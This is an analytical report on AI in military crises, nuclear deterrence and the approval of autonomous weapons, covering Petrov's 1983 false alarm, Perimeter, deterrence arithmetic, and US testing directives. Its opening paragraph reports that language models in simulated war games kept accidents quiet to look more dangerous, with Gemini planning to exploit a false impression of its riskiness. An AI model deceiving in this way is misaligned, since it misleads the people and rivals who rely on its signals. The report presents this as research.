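Accidents are particularly difficult to explain to a rival. At least one occurred in 86 per cent of Payne's games, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident. That side could have said so publicly, but some models reasoned that the accident was useful because it made them look more dangerous. Gemini, for example, planned to exploit the impression that it was more willing to take risks than it was. A rival that expects such behaviour has good reason to disbelieve an honest explanation.

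Planners can make their signals more likely to work by choosing ones that both people and sensors can detect, such as switching off a targeting radar or moving boats out of missile range. Moving the boats is harder to fake, because it gives up a position the navy would need for an attack. The government should also send the same message directly to the other side's leaders, in case their software discards the signal.

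Published rules of conduct for uncrewed craft would make their movements easier to interpret. Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a war game by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution in which experts considered how American uncrewed systems could avoid collisions and escalation with Chinese ones. The experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China rejected or broke them. For instance, if a navy's boats always keep a certain distance, the other side can learn to treat that distance as normal without signing an agreement.

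A force can also test whether its own systems respond to an enemy's restraint. It could run its planning software 100 times on a crisis in which the enemy pauses, and 100 times on the same crisis without the pause. If the software recommends an attack in 58 runs with the pause and 60 without it, the pause has probably made little difference. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of two, so a test of this size would reveal a large effect but not a small one.

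If the pause has no effect on the software, the developers can change it, but a system that always reduces its attacks when the enemy pauses is easy to deceive. An enemy who learns what counts as a concession could stop its boats for an hour to reload. A safer design reports any apparent concession to an officer and delays attacks that can wait, while continuing to shoot down incoming missiles. The officer may still misread the enemy's intention, but the decision no longer depends on whether the software had a category for the enemy's action.

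## Nuclear forces: does uncertainty deter or tempt?

A leader who misreads a nuclear warning may cause a war that kills millions, and may have only minutes to avoid it. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher asked whether "weapons of unknowable potency" make war more or less likely. Nuclear strategists have argued over a similar question since the 1950s and have found good reasons for both answers.

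### What a second-strike force is for

Deterrence is an attempt to stop an opponent from acting by making the action look worse than doing nothing. Lonergan (2025) summarises Schelling's classic account in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. The threat must be clear and credible, and must endanger something the opponent values. It must also include some reassurance, because an opponent that expects punishment either way has no reason to hold back.

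Nuclear states mostly deter by threatening to retaliate. That threat is not credible if an attacker can destroy their weapons first, so they try to keep a second-strike force, meaning weapons that can survive an attack and strike back. Submarines survive by hiding in the ocean, and mobile launchers by moving around on land. Missiles in silos cannot be hidden, but an attacker has to hit all of them. Someone who can give the order to retaliate must also survive, along with a radio link to carry it.

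If both sides have such forces, neither gains much by striking first. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, uses "strategic stability" to mean a balance in which nobody has to start or escalate a war they don't want. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that neither side then feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis.

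A state that doubts its missiles would survive a first strike may plan to launch on warning, which means firing them when sensors indicate an attack but before the first warhead lands. This prevents the missiles from being destroyed before use, but a false alarm could start a war. According to *Reducing Accidental Launch Risk*, the United States and the Soviet Union apparently thought the option was worth the risk or that the risk was manageable.

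### The false alarm of 1983

Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which gave leaders at most about 15 minutes to decide. A satellite system called Oko was supposed to extend this to perhaps 30 minutes by detecting launches. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), Oko went into service in late 1982 although it was not fully ready.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the centre near Moscow that checked Oko's alarms. The system reported a missile launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, then four more. Petrov had about ten minutes to decide whether the alarm was real. He judged it false, but did not relax until the missiles should have landed.

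*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives the most detailed technical account of the false alarm. The satellite on duty was almost 32,000 km up and viewed the missile fields at a grazing angle, which normally kept reflected sunlight out of its infrared sensor. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up. High clouds over Montana then probably reflected sunlight into the sensor, and the computer counted more launches as different clouds caught the light. Forden and colleagues call the cloud explanation a guess, but note in its support that the Soviet Union apparently dedicated another satellite the following year to watching the same fields from a very different angle.

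Petrov's main reason for doubt was that nobody starts a war with five missiles. He also mentioned that the ground radars showed nothing, but this can't have been much evidence at first. If satellites gave 30 minutes' warning and radars 15, a real missile wouldn't have appeared on radar for the first 15 minutes. His work as a software engineer may have helped more. He spent most of his time improving Oko's programs, so he knew what it was like when it went wrong.

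The false alarm is well documented, and Petrov's former commander disclosed it in the early 1990s. The evidence for what Petrov thought and did comes mainly from his later interviews. Accounts disagree about how much depended on him. Russia Matters reports that the computer sent the alerts to the General Staff automatically, while Forden and colleagues say only that it may have done so.

It is even less certain whether a war would have followed. FAS's *Strategic Command and Control* says that the Soviet system was built on launch on warning, but the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) says that by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had deliberately chosen to absorb an attack before retaliating. Romeo Squared (2021), a blog that draws on Podvig's research, concludes from this that Petrov did not save the world. That goes too far, because frightened leaders may not follow a plan written in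 calmer years. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials did, to varying degrees, fear a Western first strike in 1983.

### Doubt as a safeguard

In Petrov's case, the safeguard was a person who could check the computer's output against information the computer didn't have. The same kind of check had helped in 1960, when an American radar in Greenland wrongly identified the rising moon as a large Soviet attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which made an attack very unlikely.

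Petrov's rule about five missiles would not have helped in November 1979, when somebody loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, because a realistic exercise shows the sort of attack that planners expect. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack. Learning could make this problem worse, because the system would learn to recognise attacks like those on a training tape. No nuclear missile attack has ever taken place, so, as Horowitz points out, developers would have to train a warning system on simulated ones.

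*Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) describes how the United States readied its nuclear bombers in 1979, then stood down after radar and satellite reports showed that nothing was coming. Those reports came from outside the computer that held the tape.

But human doubt is not very dependable. Petrov was convinced that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack. His superiors praised him, then interrogated him, then reprimanded him for errors in the logbook. An officer who heard about this might reasonably have decided to report the next alarm.

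### Perimeter, or retaliation without the leaders

The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, known informally as the Dead Hand, in case a strike on Moscow killed everyone who could order retaliation. Colonel Valery Yarynich had the job of perfecting this "partially automatic" system (West Hawaii Today, 2012).

According to most accounts, as Horowitz summarises them, Perimeter would notify the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack and wait for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to launch. In this version, people still carried out the launch, but the system determined whether they received the authority to do so. It is well established that the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, and named participants have described it. The details of how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed remain disputed.

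Yarynich and another participant, Zheleznyakov, told Wired that the Soviets had built Perimeter partly to deter themselves, according to Warfare Sims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who hears an alarm can wait if he believes that retaliation is certain even if he dies, and if the alarm is false, no missiles are launched. The argument is sensible, but both men had worked on the system and had some reason to present it as a form of restraint.

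If the machine was meant to calm the Kremlin, that would also explain the secrecy, since only the Kremlin had to know about it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a secret doomsday machine fails to deter anybody.

Perimeter gave leaders more time but introduced a new kind of error, because it had to detect correctly both that an attack had happened and that the leadership was dead. Requiring two conditions is safer than requiring one only if a single event cannot produce both. A large accident near a command post might look like an attack and also cut the telephone lines, making it seem that the leadership was dead.

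### Chance as a threat, and fear of being second

The best-known argument that uncertainty deters is Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". A threat to start a nuclear war on purpose is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be suicidal. But a government can believably take a step after which war might break out even if nobody wants it. During the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships forced a Soviet submarine to dive. Its captain came to believe that war had begun and was ready to fire a nuclear torpedo, but one of the two other officers whose agreement he needed refused. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had planned this, and this kind of danger makes leaders on both sides want to back away.

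Autonomous weapons could add to this danger. An attacker that cannot predict how the defender's machines will react cannot count on keeping a war limited. Lonergan agrees that autonomy may make a threat more credible, but warns that it can also destroy reassurance. If machines carry out the punishment and nobody can call them off, the opponent gains little by backing down. Reassurance may fail even if the opponent only doubts that the owner can call them off.

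Other theorists concluded that uncertainty is a cause of war. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states can go to war because each has private information about its own strength and reasons to misrepresent it. A state may bluff, or hide a capability to keep the enemy from countering it. The two sides then enter a crisis with different estimates of who would win.

Schelling illustrated the reciprocal fear of surprise attack with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same.

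### A worked example

Suppose a state is considering a first strike against its rival's nuclear forces. Success is worth 1, and failure, which brings retaliation, is worth −9. If the chance of success is p, the strike is worth p − 9(1 − p) on average, or 10p − 9, so it is worthwhile only when p is above 90 per cent. If everyone knows that the chance is 60 per cent, the strike is worth −3 and the rival's force deters the state from attacking.

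Now suppose the rival keeps so much secret that assessors are equally likely to put the strike's chance of success at 25 per cent or 95 per cent. The average estimate is still 60 per cent, but a leader who believes 95 per cent values the strike at +0.5, so half of leaders would attack. If the true chance is still 60 per cent, they would be making a terrible mistake. If each crisis brings a new, independent assessment, the chance that a leader would favour an attack in at least one of five crises is about 97 per cent (1 − 0.5^5).

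This result depends on the leader taking the assessment at face value. If she knew that equally good analysts could just as easily have said 25 per cent, she would go back to 60 per cent and wait. Uncertainty deters a leader who is aware of it, but when her staff or software turns it into a confident number, she is tempted to act.

The result also depends on the true chance of success. If it were 95 per cent and everybody knew it, every leader in the example would attack. The same confusion would deter half of them. Secrecy therefore protects a vulnerable force but can endanger a strong one.

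Fear of being struck first can make a leader attack even when she expects to lose by it. Suppose being struck first has a payoff of −10 and waiting without being struck has a payoff of 0. If q is the chance of being struck, waiting has an expected payoff of −10q. A leader who believes her own strike has a 60 per cent chance of success still has an expected payoff of −3 from attacking, but she prefers that to waiting once q exceeds 30 per cent.

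| Believed chance of success | Average value of attacking | Chance of being struck above which she attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −6.5 | 65% |
| 60% | −3 | 30% |
| 80% | −1 | 10% |
| 95% | +0.5 | 0% |

In the table, the leader attacks when p and q add up to more than 90 per cent. If two such leaders each put p at 60 per cent and q, the chance of being struck, at 25 per cent, both wait. If a false alarm raises q to 35 per cent, both prefer to attack. Each can work out that the other does too, so their fear of being struck is now justified, although neither wanted a war.

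A loss of 9 is far too small to represent nuclear retaliation. If the loss is 999 for failure and 1,000 for being struck first, a leader attacking only for gain would need a 99.9 per cent chance of success. But a leader who fears being struck first, and who puts the chance of success at 60 per cent, would still attack once the chance of being struck passed 39.9 per cent, which is not much higher than before. More destructive weapons therefore greatly deter attacks made for gain but do little to deter attacks made out of fear.

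### Could AI expose the hidden forces?

*Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) distinguishes the risks of a state's own AI, such as a warning system that makes mistakes, from those of an adversary's AI, which might find the state's submarines and launchers.

Nuclear forces that rely on hiding could become easier to find. A submarine survives because it is very small compared with the ocean, but sensors in narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect each one that goes through, and software could combine those detections with other data. Drones could follow mobile launchers on land. In the example, these methods would raise p towards 90 per cent.

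However, a disarming strike has to destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons. If a navy has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of ten submarines, and its failures are independent, it has about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten (0.95^10). To raise that to 90 per cent, it needs about a 99 per cent chance against each one. If the failures are not independent, a 95 per cent chance against each submarine could mean anything from a 50 to a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all. Two teams of analysts could therefore reasonably disagree about whether a strike would be worthwhile, even if they had the same trial results.

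Horowitz thinks it is unclear whether AI will expose mobile missile launchers and submarines, and he lists practical obstacles. A launcher can move while the attacker is sending its position to a missile and while the missile is in flight. Small underwater drones have limited power and can't easily communicate, and watching even the known passages that submarines use would take a very large number of sensors.

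*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, sets out Geist's argument that more data does not remove uncertainty. Some of the data is wrong or planted by the enemy, and an analyst needs a theory of what to ignore, which cannot come from the data itself. The number of possibilities to check also grows faster than computers can keep up with. Twenty objects, each of which may be a launcher or a decoy, allow about a million combinations (2^20), and forty about a trillion. Lin adds that this growth applies to the worst case. Many real situations may be easier, and an approximate answer may be enough, though a defender who hides launchers is trying to create the worst case.

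Geist also argues that the defender will react, since it knows its own forces better than the attacker does and can test decoys and jamming against a simulated attack. He expects AI to become, in a phrase Lonergan quotes, a "fog of war machine" that helps the side hiding its forces more than the side searching for them, so that deterrence holds.

History supports his view. Lin recalls that in 1996 the US Air Force chief of staff predicted that it would be possible, in the first quarter of the 21st century, to find and target anything that moves on the surface of the earth. That period has ended, and nobody has publicly demonstrated anything close to this.

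The worked example shows a gap in Geist's argument, however. Deception preserves deterrence only if the attacker knows it may be deceived. If decoys cause the attacker's software to record every launcher as found, the launchers are safe, but the attacker now believes the 95 per cent figure and may strike. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 99 per cent until just before it lost, and a system that tracks submarines could produce an equally high estimate with as little basis.

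The strongest case for exposure rests on new kinds of sensor rather than on processing more data. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers what would happen if by 2030 AI made undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the technology would have made a century of progress. The paper mentions research on superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make it easier to detect the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull. Geist's argument about data offers little reassurance against a new kind of sensor. But the tenfold figure is an illustration from a company that sells AI, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has confirmed such a breakthrough and that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science.

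### Which states would take the risk

Horowitz asks which states would be willing to put unreliable AI near nuclear weapons. He argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike force, the less reason it has to take the risk. A government that expects enough of its submarines to survive an attack can accept slow, old-fashioned procedures, but one that fears losing its whole force in the first hour may accept automated warning or give officers advance authority to launch. He suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted than the United States. He also links Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers to its sense that its conventional forces are weaker.

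Perimeter fits this argument well. The Soviet Union had plenty of weapons, with tens of thousands of warheads at its peak (Podvig 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). But it feared that the people who would give the launch order could be killed, so it used Perimeter to automate that order.

Horowitz also expects people to trust AI too much at first, too little after some accidents, and eventually about as much as it deserves. He considers the first stage the most dangerous, because a warning officer would then be least likely to doubt the machine. Too little trust could also be harmful, since good software might expose a false alarm sooner. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) likewise argues that AI could improve early warning and make second-strike forces more resilient. The Soviet Oko system is a reason for caution,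 because it was meant to give leaders more time but also produced the false alarm.

The weak point in Horowitz's argument is that a government's confidence in its nuclear forces can change. If AI, or even a rumour about AI, makes a government doubt its submarines, it may turn to the automation he warns about. Its rival would then see the change and become more afraid of an accidental launch. Horowitz describes how states tend to behave at a given moment, but AI could turn a confident state into a doubtful one, or the reverse.

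The danger may also start outside the nuclear forces. Lin imagines an AI system authorized to attack satellites that guide an adversary's conventional weapons. If the adversary also uses those satellites for its nuclear forces, it may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. Horowitz adds that governments may fear losing a fast conventional war before they can decide anything, though he notes that their nuclear plans already account for conventional defeat.

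### What evidence would separate these views

Horowitz says plainly that there is not yet enough evidence to decide, and the three arguments would need different kinds.

To test exposure against concealment, a navy could have its best software search for its own submarines while they use every countermeasure they have. The important measure is how long the searchers can track a submarine accurately enough to attack it, since a single detection is of little use an hour later. A navy that needs the search to succeed 99 per cent of the time would want about 300 trials without a miss, because a system with exactly that success rate would get through 300 in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. Even then, the results might not apply to an adversary's submarines, because the trials would use the navy's own.

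Geist's view also implies that attackers will know how little they know. The same exercises could test this if the searchers had to say, before seeing the results, how sure they were that they had found everything. If they are usually too confident, deterrence may fail even though hiding works.

If Horowitz is right, insecure nuclear states will automate first. This is hard to test because only nine states have nuclear weapons, they differ in many other ways, and they keep these arrangements secret. Horowitz also suggests that autocrats may favour automation because they distrust their own soldiers, so evidence that North Korea had automated its warning system would fit both explanations. Stronger evidence would be a state that changed its procedures soon after losing confidence in its submarines, or went back to slower procedures after building better submarines.

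Governments could collect much of this evidence, but a navy that learned its submarines were easy to find would be very unlikely to publish it.

### Keeping the decision with people

Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide on a nuclear launch. The United States, Britain and France have committed to human control. In November 2024, according to the Chinese account that Lin quotes, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both said that people, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was useful for two rivals to say this together, but the commitment covers only the final decision, and neither side can check the other's compliance by looking at its computers.

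Lin's main objection is that a state could keep such a promise and its leader could still have little to go on except the computer's answer, as the Patriot crew did when it fired on the Tornado. He describes a fully automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the leader.

A stronger commitment would cover what the person sees. Warning officers could have at least one source that the AI system has not processed, ideally from a sensor that works on a different physical principle, so that sunlight on clouds cannot mislead both sensors. They also need to know that nobody will punish them for doubting an alarm. A state could adopt these rules without an international agreement. Horowitz expects insecure states to be the least willing to sign an agreement on human control, though their signatures would matter most.

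AI can still be useful elsewhere in a nuclear force. Lin considers an application less risky if mistakes do little harm, if people have time to review the output and can check it against known facts, and if the rest of the system works without it. Predicting which missile parts will wear out meets these conditions, while judging within ten minutes whether an attack is under way meets almost none of them. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) also says that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. But he wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how crises escalate. Payne's simulated crises suggest that it would have to word its questions very carefully.

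### Forces that can wait

Survivable forces remove the need to decide immediately whether an alarm is real, because a leader's weapons would still be usable after an attack. They also give a rival less reason to strike first. In the example, if better submarines lower the rival's estimate of the chance that its strike would succeed from 60 to 25 per cent, the rival has to be 65 per cent sure of being attacked, rather than 30 per cent, before it prefers to go first.

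Lin points out that a state could reduce the danger of false alarms by giving up missiles in silos, which it might feel obliged to launch on warning, though he doesn't say whether it should. Podvig, whom Romeo Squared quotes, thinks instead that Soviet silo missiles with several warheads each can improve stability if their owner plans to use them properly, which for the Soviet leadership meant responding only to a confirmed attack. The disagreement is partly about whether leaders would stick to that plan while their screens showed incoming missiles. They would have less reason to break it if they had no silos. But a state that has only submarines would be in serious trouble if the forecasts about undersea sensing came true, so it makes sense to keep more than one kind of force.

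In *Stabilizing Decisions*, the retired Russian general Vladimir Dvorkin (2015) proposed that the two presidents together give up launch on warning and stop exercises that practise it. Stopping the exercises is the more practical step, because the other side may notice a large exercise but cannot see intentions. Forces that never practise a rapid launch would presumably also become worse at it.

Uncrewed submarines that stay at sea for years might help a small nuclear power protect some of its weapons from attack. But they would have no officer aboard who could refuse to fire, as one did in 1962.

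### Saying what a system will not do

States have good reasons to hide what their weapons can do, and the example suggests that a state with a vulnerable force would be foolish to reveal it. But the state can still say what its systems will not do. For example, it might declare that none of its automated weapons will attack satellites that carry nuclear warnings, or that its underwater drones will stay out of the waters where its rival's missile submarines patrol.

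Such a promise reduces a rival's fear of being struck without changing her estimate of whether her own attack would succeed. A leader who gives her attack a 60 per cent chance of success and puts the chance of being struck at 35 per cent prefers to attack. If a believable promise lowers the second figure to 20 per cent, she waits, and she has learned nothing about how to defeat the other side's force.

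A rival may not believe a promise to keep armed drones away from its submarines. Lin argues that agreements to limit military AI are fundamentally unverifiable, because a determined state could disguise what its code is for. But a state's conduct is easier to check than its software. A rival that finds an armed drone in the prohibited waters knows that somebody has broken the promise. Finding none is weaker evidence that the promise has been kept, because the rival may have missed one. The most useful promises are therefore those whose violation would be easy to notice and take time to exploit, such as a promise to keep armed drones several days' travel from the submarines' patrol areas.

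States could also share safety methods that do not make a weapon more effective. Horowitz compares these to permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. A country gains if its enemy's weapons have good locks. Nobody has yet worked out what the equivalent for AI would be, and a method that makes a rival's software more reliable may also make it better at finding submarines.

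## Approving a weapon that cannot be fully tested

Officials who approve a weapon decide, often years before anyone fires it, how much uncertainty its crews and commanders will have to accept. If the weapon learns, nobody can test it in more than a small share of the conditions it will meet, so the officials need some other reason to trust it, or limits that make trust less necessary. The US defence department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets out detailed rules for such decisions.

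### What the US directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive's current text, requires designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department does not define "appropriate". An officer who sends a weapon to search one valley for an hour might meet the standard without seeing any of the targets. As CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack, though many people think it does one or the other.

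The rules on testing are more specific and require developers to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses practicable countermeasures. Developers must also look for unanticipated behaviour. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator for input. The department counts decoys, jamming and unexpected situations among the causes of failure, so a weapon that attacks a decoy has failed even if it worked as designed.

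The directive requires more demanding testing when an unintended attack would do more harm. The aim is to reduce such attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, but the directive sets no minimum number of trials or maximum failure rate.

Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt. In the second review, they check that training and doctrine are ready, that somebody will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

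Testing continues after the weapon enters service. The department must test any change to check that critical safety features still work. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. A person selects their target or a specific group of targets, such as one formation of tanks. A drone that looks for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a type of tank is not a specific group. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating such definitions. People still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

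The department also exempts weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire at objects, not people. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. All these weapons must still pass the tests. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons, so an AI agent that breaks into enemy networks needs no approval under it.

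The exemption for crewed ships and bases fits the long record of such defences. The one for uncrewed vessels is harder to justify because it is not restricted to sudden or mass attacks. It might cover armed boats in a disputed strait whose automatic return fire could start a battle. Both exemptions apply only to "supervised" weapons, which the department defines as those that operators can stop before they do unacceptable damage. Nobody can do that in a seven-second exchange of missiles, so a strict reading would exclude the boats, along with some of the fastest ship defences.

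*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It does not require real-time supervision, because people would sometimes be too slow, for example when defending a ship against hypersonic missiles. The British policy sets a standard for the weapon in use, while the American directive also specifies who must sign and what they must check. Both leave their central phrase open to interpretation, but the American procedure is easier to audit because an investigator can check whether the right officials signed.

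Outsiders have had little to audit. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that as of 2019 nobody outside the department knew of a weapon that had been through the senior review. In January 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision, with its flowchart and a working group to advise developers, had turned a vague process into one that people could follow, but they saw no major new restrictions in it.

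### The rules in late 2026

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 ordered the department, which his administration calls the Department of War, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to be public as of late November. One may still exist, since the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

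That doctrine allows for a future in which the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This describes current practice, which the 2023 directive would not prevent the department from changing.

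The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, examined how developers follow the department's separate guidelines on responsible AI. It surveyed officials from 10 of more than 300 military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after fielding, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps to teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But senior reviewers must verify before fielding that a system will be monitored, and they cannot do so if the project's own staff don't know.

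Meanwhile the department wants faster approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September. Officials must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of use, and should complete legal reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need. They can give interim or time-limited approval if tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The memorandum does not authorise compromises to public safety, according to the department's release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

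Counting delay as a risk is sensible, since a base without a defence against drones may lose people while it waits. Time-limited approval also suits a weapon about which little is known. The rule on repeated reviews works less well for software that learns. Engineers can say what has changed when they replace a gun barrel, but after retraining a classifier they may need to test it again to find out whether the change was material.

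### What 300 successful trials prove

Suppose a weapon completes 300 independent trials without a failure. A weapon that fails 1 per cent of the time would have only about a 5 per cent chance of doing this, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The true rate may be much lower, but the trials cannot rule out ten failures in every 1,000 uses.

With no failures in n trials, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

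| Independent trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 1,000 uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

If each trial uses up a $100,000 missile, the trials in the last row would cost $3 billion. Simulation is far cheaper, and the directive encourages it, but a simulated town contains only the vehicles, shadows and people that programmers put there.

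A single failure in the 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 per cent. Developers will want to fix the fault and count the other 299 successes as evidence for the repaired weapon, but strictly those successes came from different software.

### When trials are not independent

Copies of one program tend to fail together. Suppose a force launches 100 identical weapons a day, with an average failure rate of 1 per cent. If the failures are independent, about one weapon fails each day, and five or more fail on only about one day in 300. Now suppose the software works perfectly except in a certain kind of haze, which occurs on one day in 100. The average failure rate is the same, but all 100 weapons fail on the hazy day. Testers who flew 300 trials over three days, 100 a day, would have a 97 per cent chance of missing the haze (0.99^3). Those flights count as only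 three trials for this fault, so using n = 300 in the table's 3/n rule would overstate how well it had been tested.

Testers can learn more from the same 300 flights by spreading them over many different days, places and targets. But they can vary only the conditions they think of, and the enemy chooses conditions too. Suppose vehicles can use 1,000 kinds of disguise and the weapon fails against one of them. If vehicles choose disguises at random, the weapon fails 0.1 per cent of the time. An enemy with 20 units, each trying a new disguise every week, can try all 1,000 in 50 weeks. Once the units know which one works, they can all use it, and the failure rate approaches 100 per cent. The trials measured the failure rate only against an enemy who wasn't searching for a weakness, so the directive's demand for tests against an adaptive adversary matters more than the number of flights. Such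 tests need a well-funded team that tries to defeat the weapon, as KataGo's attackers did.

Retraining weakens the evidence from earlier trials by an amount that nobody can calculate exactly. Suppose a weapon passed 300 trials without a failure, and after an update the new version passes another 50. If the update changed nothing that matters, all 350 trials count, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If the old trials are irrelevant to the new version, only the 50 new ones count, and the limit is 5.8 per cent. A planner who counts each old trial as a tenth of a new one gets 3.7 per cent. Choosing between these figures requires a judgement about software that people do not fully understand.

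Small updates also add up. If each has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss, a weapon updated monthly has about a 22 per cent chance of carrying at least one such fault after a year. Each of the twelve changes may be too small to count as substantial, so the weapon could become quite different from the one that officials approved without another review. Units in Ukraine update their drones more than once a month. Repeating the senior review after a set number of updates, whatever their size, would be a simple remedy.

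Combat is the most realistic test there is, but when many systems are compared, the best combat record may also be partly luck. Project Agincourt is a Pentagon programme to speed up the adoption of autonomous weapons. In October 2026 two officials said that competitions, exercises and combat performance will decide which systems the department buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. If 50 systems each fly 20 missions, and each has an 80 per cent chance of success on every mission, there is a 44 per cent chance that at least one will have a perfect record. The department should therefore test the winning system again before relying on its record.

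### A gun at sea and a drone over a town

A force that cannot run more tests can narrow the weapon's operating limits, which reduces what the tests have to prove. The number of things the weapon will examine but must not attack is important, because multiplying it by the chance of mistaking each one for a target gives roughly the chance of a wrong attack.

The table compares a gun that defends a ship on the open sea with a loitering weapon that searches a town for military trucks. The captain switches the gun on for ten minutes during a missile attack, and it fires only at fast objects coming towards the ship. Friendly aircraft have orders to stay away, so one comes within range in only one use out of 50. The loitering weapon spends an hour over the town and detects 600 civilian vehicles. The table assumes that each weapon has passed 300 trials with objects it must not attack, so its error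 rate could still be 1 per cent. The last column shows how many of these trials each weapon would have to pass, without a mistake, to bring the chance of a wrong attack down to 1 in 5,000 per use.

| Weapon and limits | Non-targets examined per use | Chance of a wrong attack per use | Trials needed for 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun, ten minutes, open sea | 0.02 | 1 in 5,000 | 300 |
| Loitering weapon, one hour, town | 600 | Almost certain | 9 million |
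| Loitering weapon, ten minutes, fenced military depot | 0.5 | 1 in 200 | 7,500 |

The numbers are invented, but more realistic ones would hardly close the wide gap between the first two rows. No test programme could provide nine million varied trials with real vehicles. Moving the loitering weapon to a depot and cutting its time to ten minutes does more than any number of trials a force could pay for.

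Limits also have a drawback, because an enemy who discovers that the weapon attacks only inside the depot's fence will park outside it. And the calculation is accurate only if non-targets stay away as claimed. If a friendly helicopter returns by an unplanned route, the chance of a wrong attack in that use is 1 in 100, which is 50 times the average. The Patriot crews had too little information to notice such an exception. The calculation also leaves out the effects of a correct hit, such as a fire that spreads from the depot to nearby houses.

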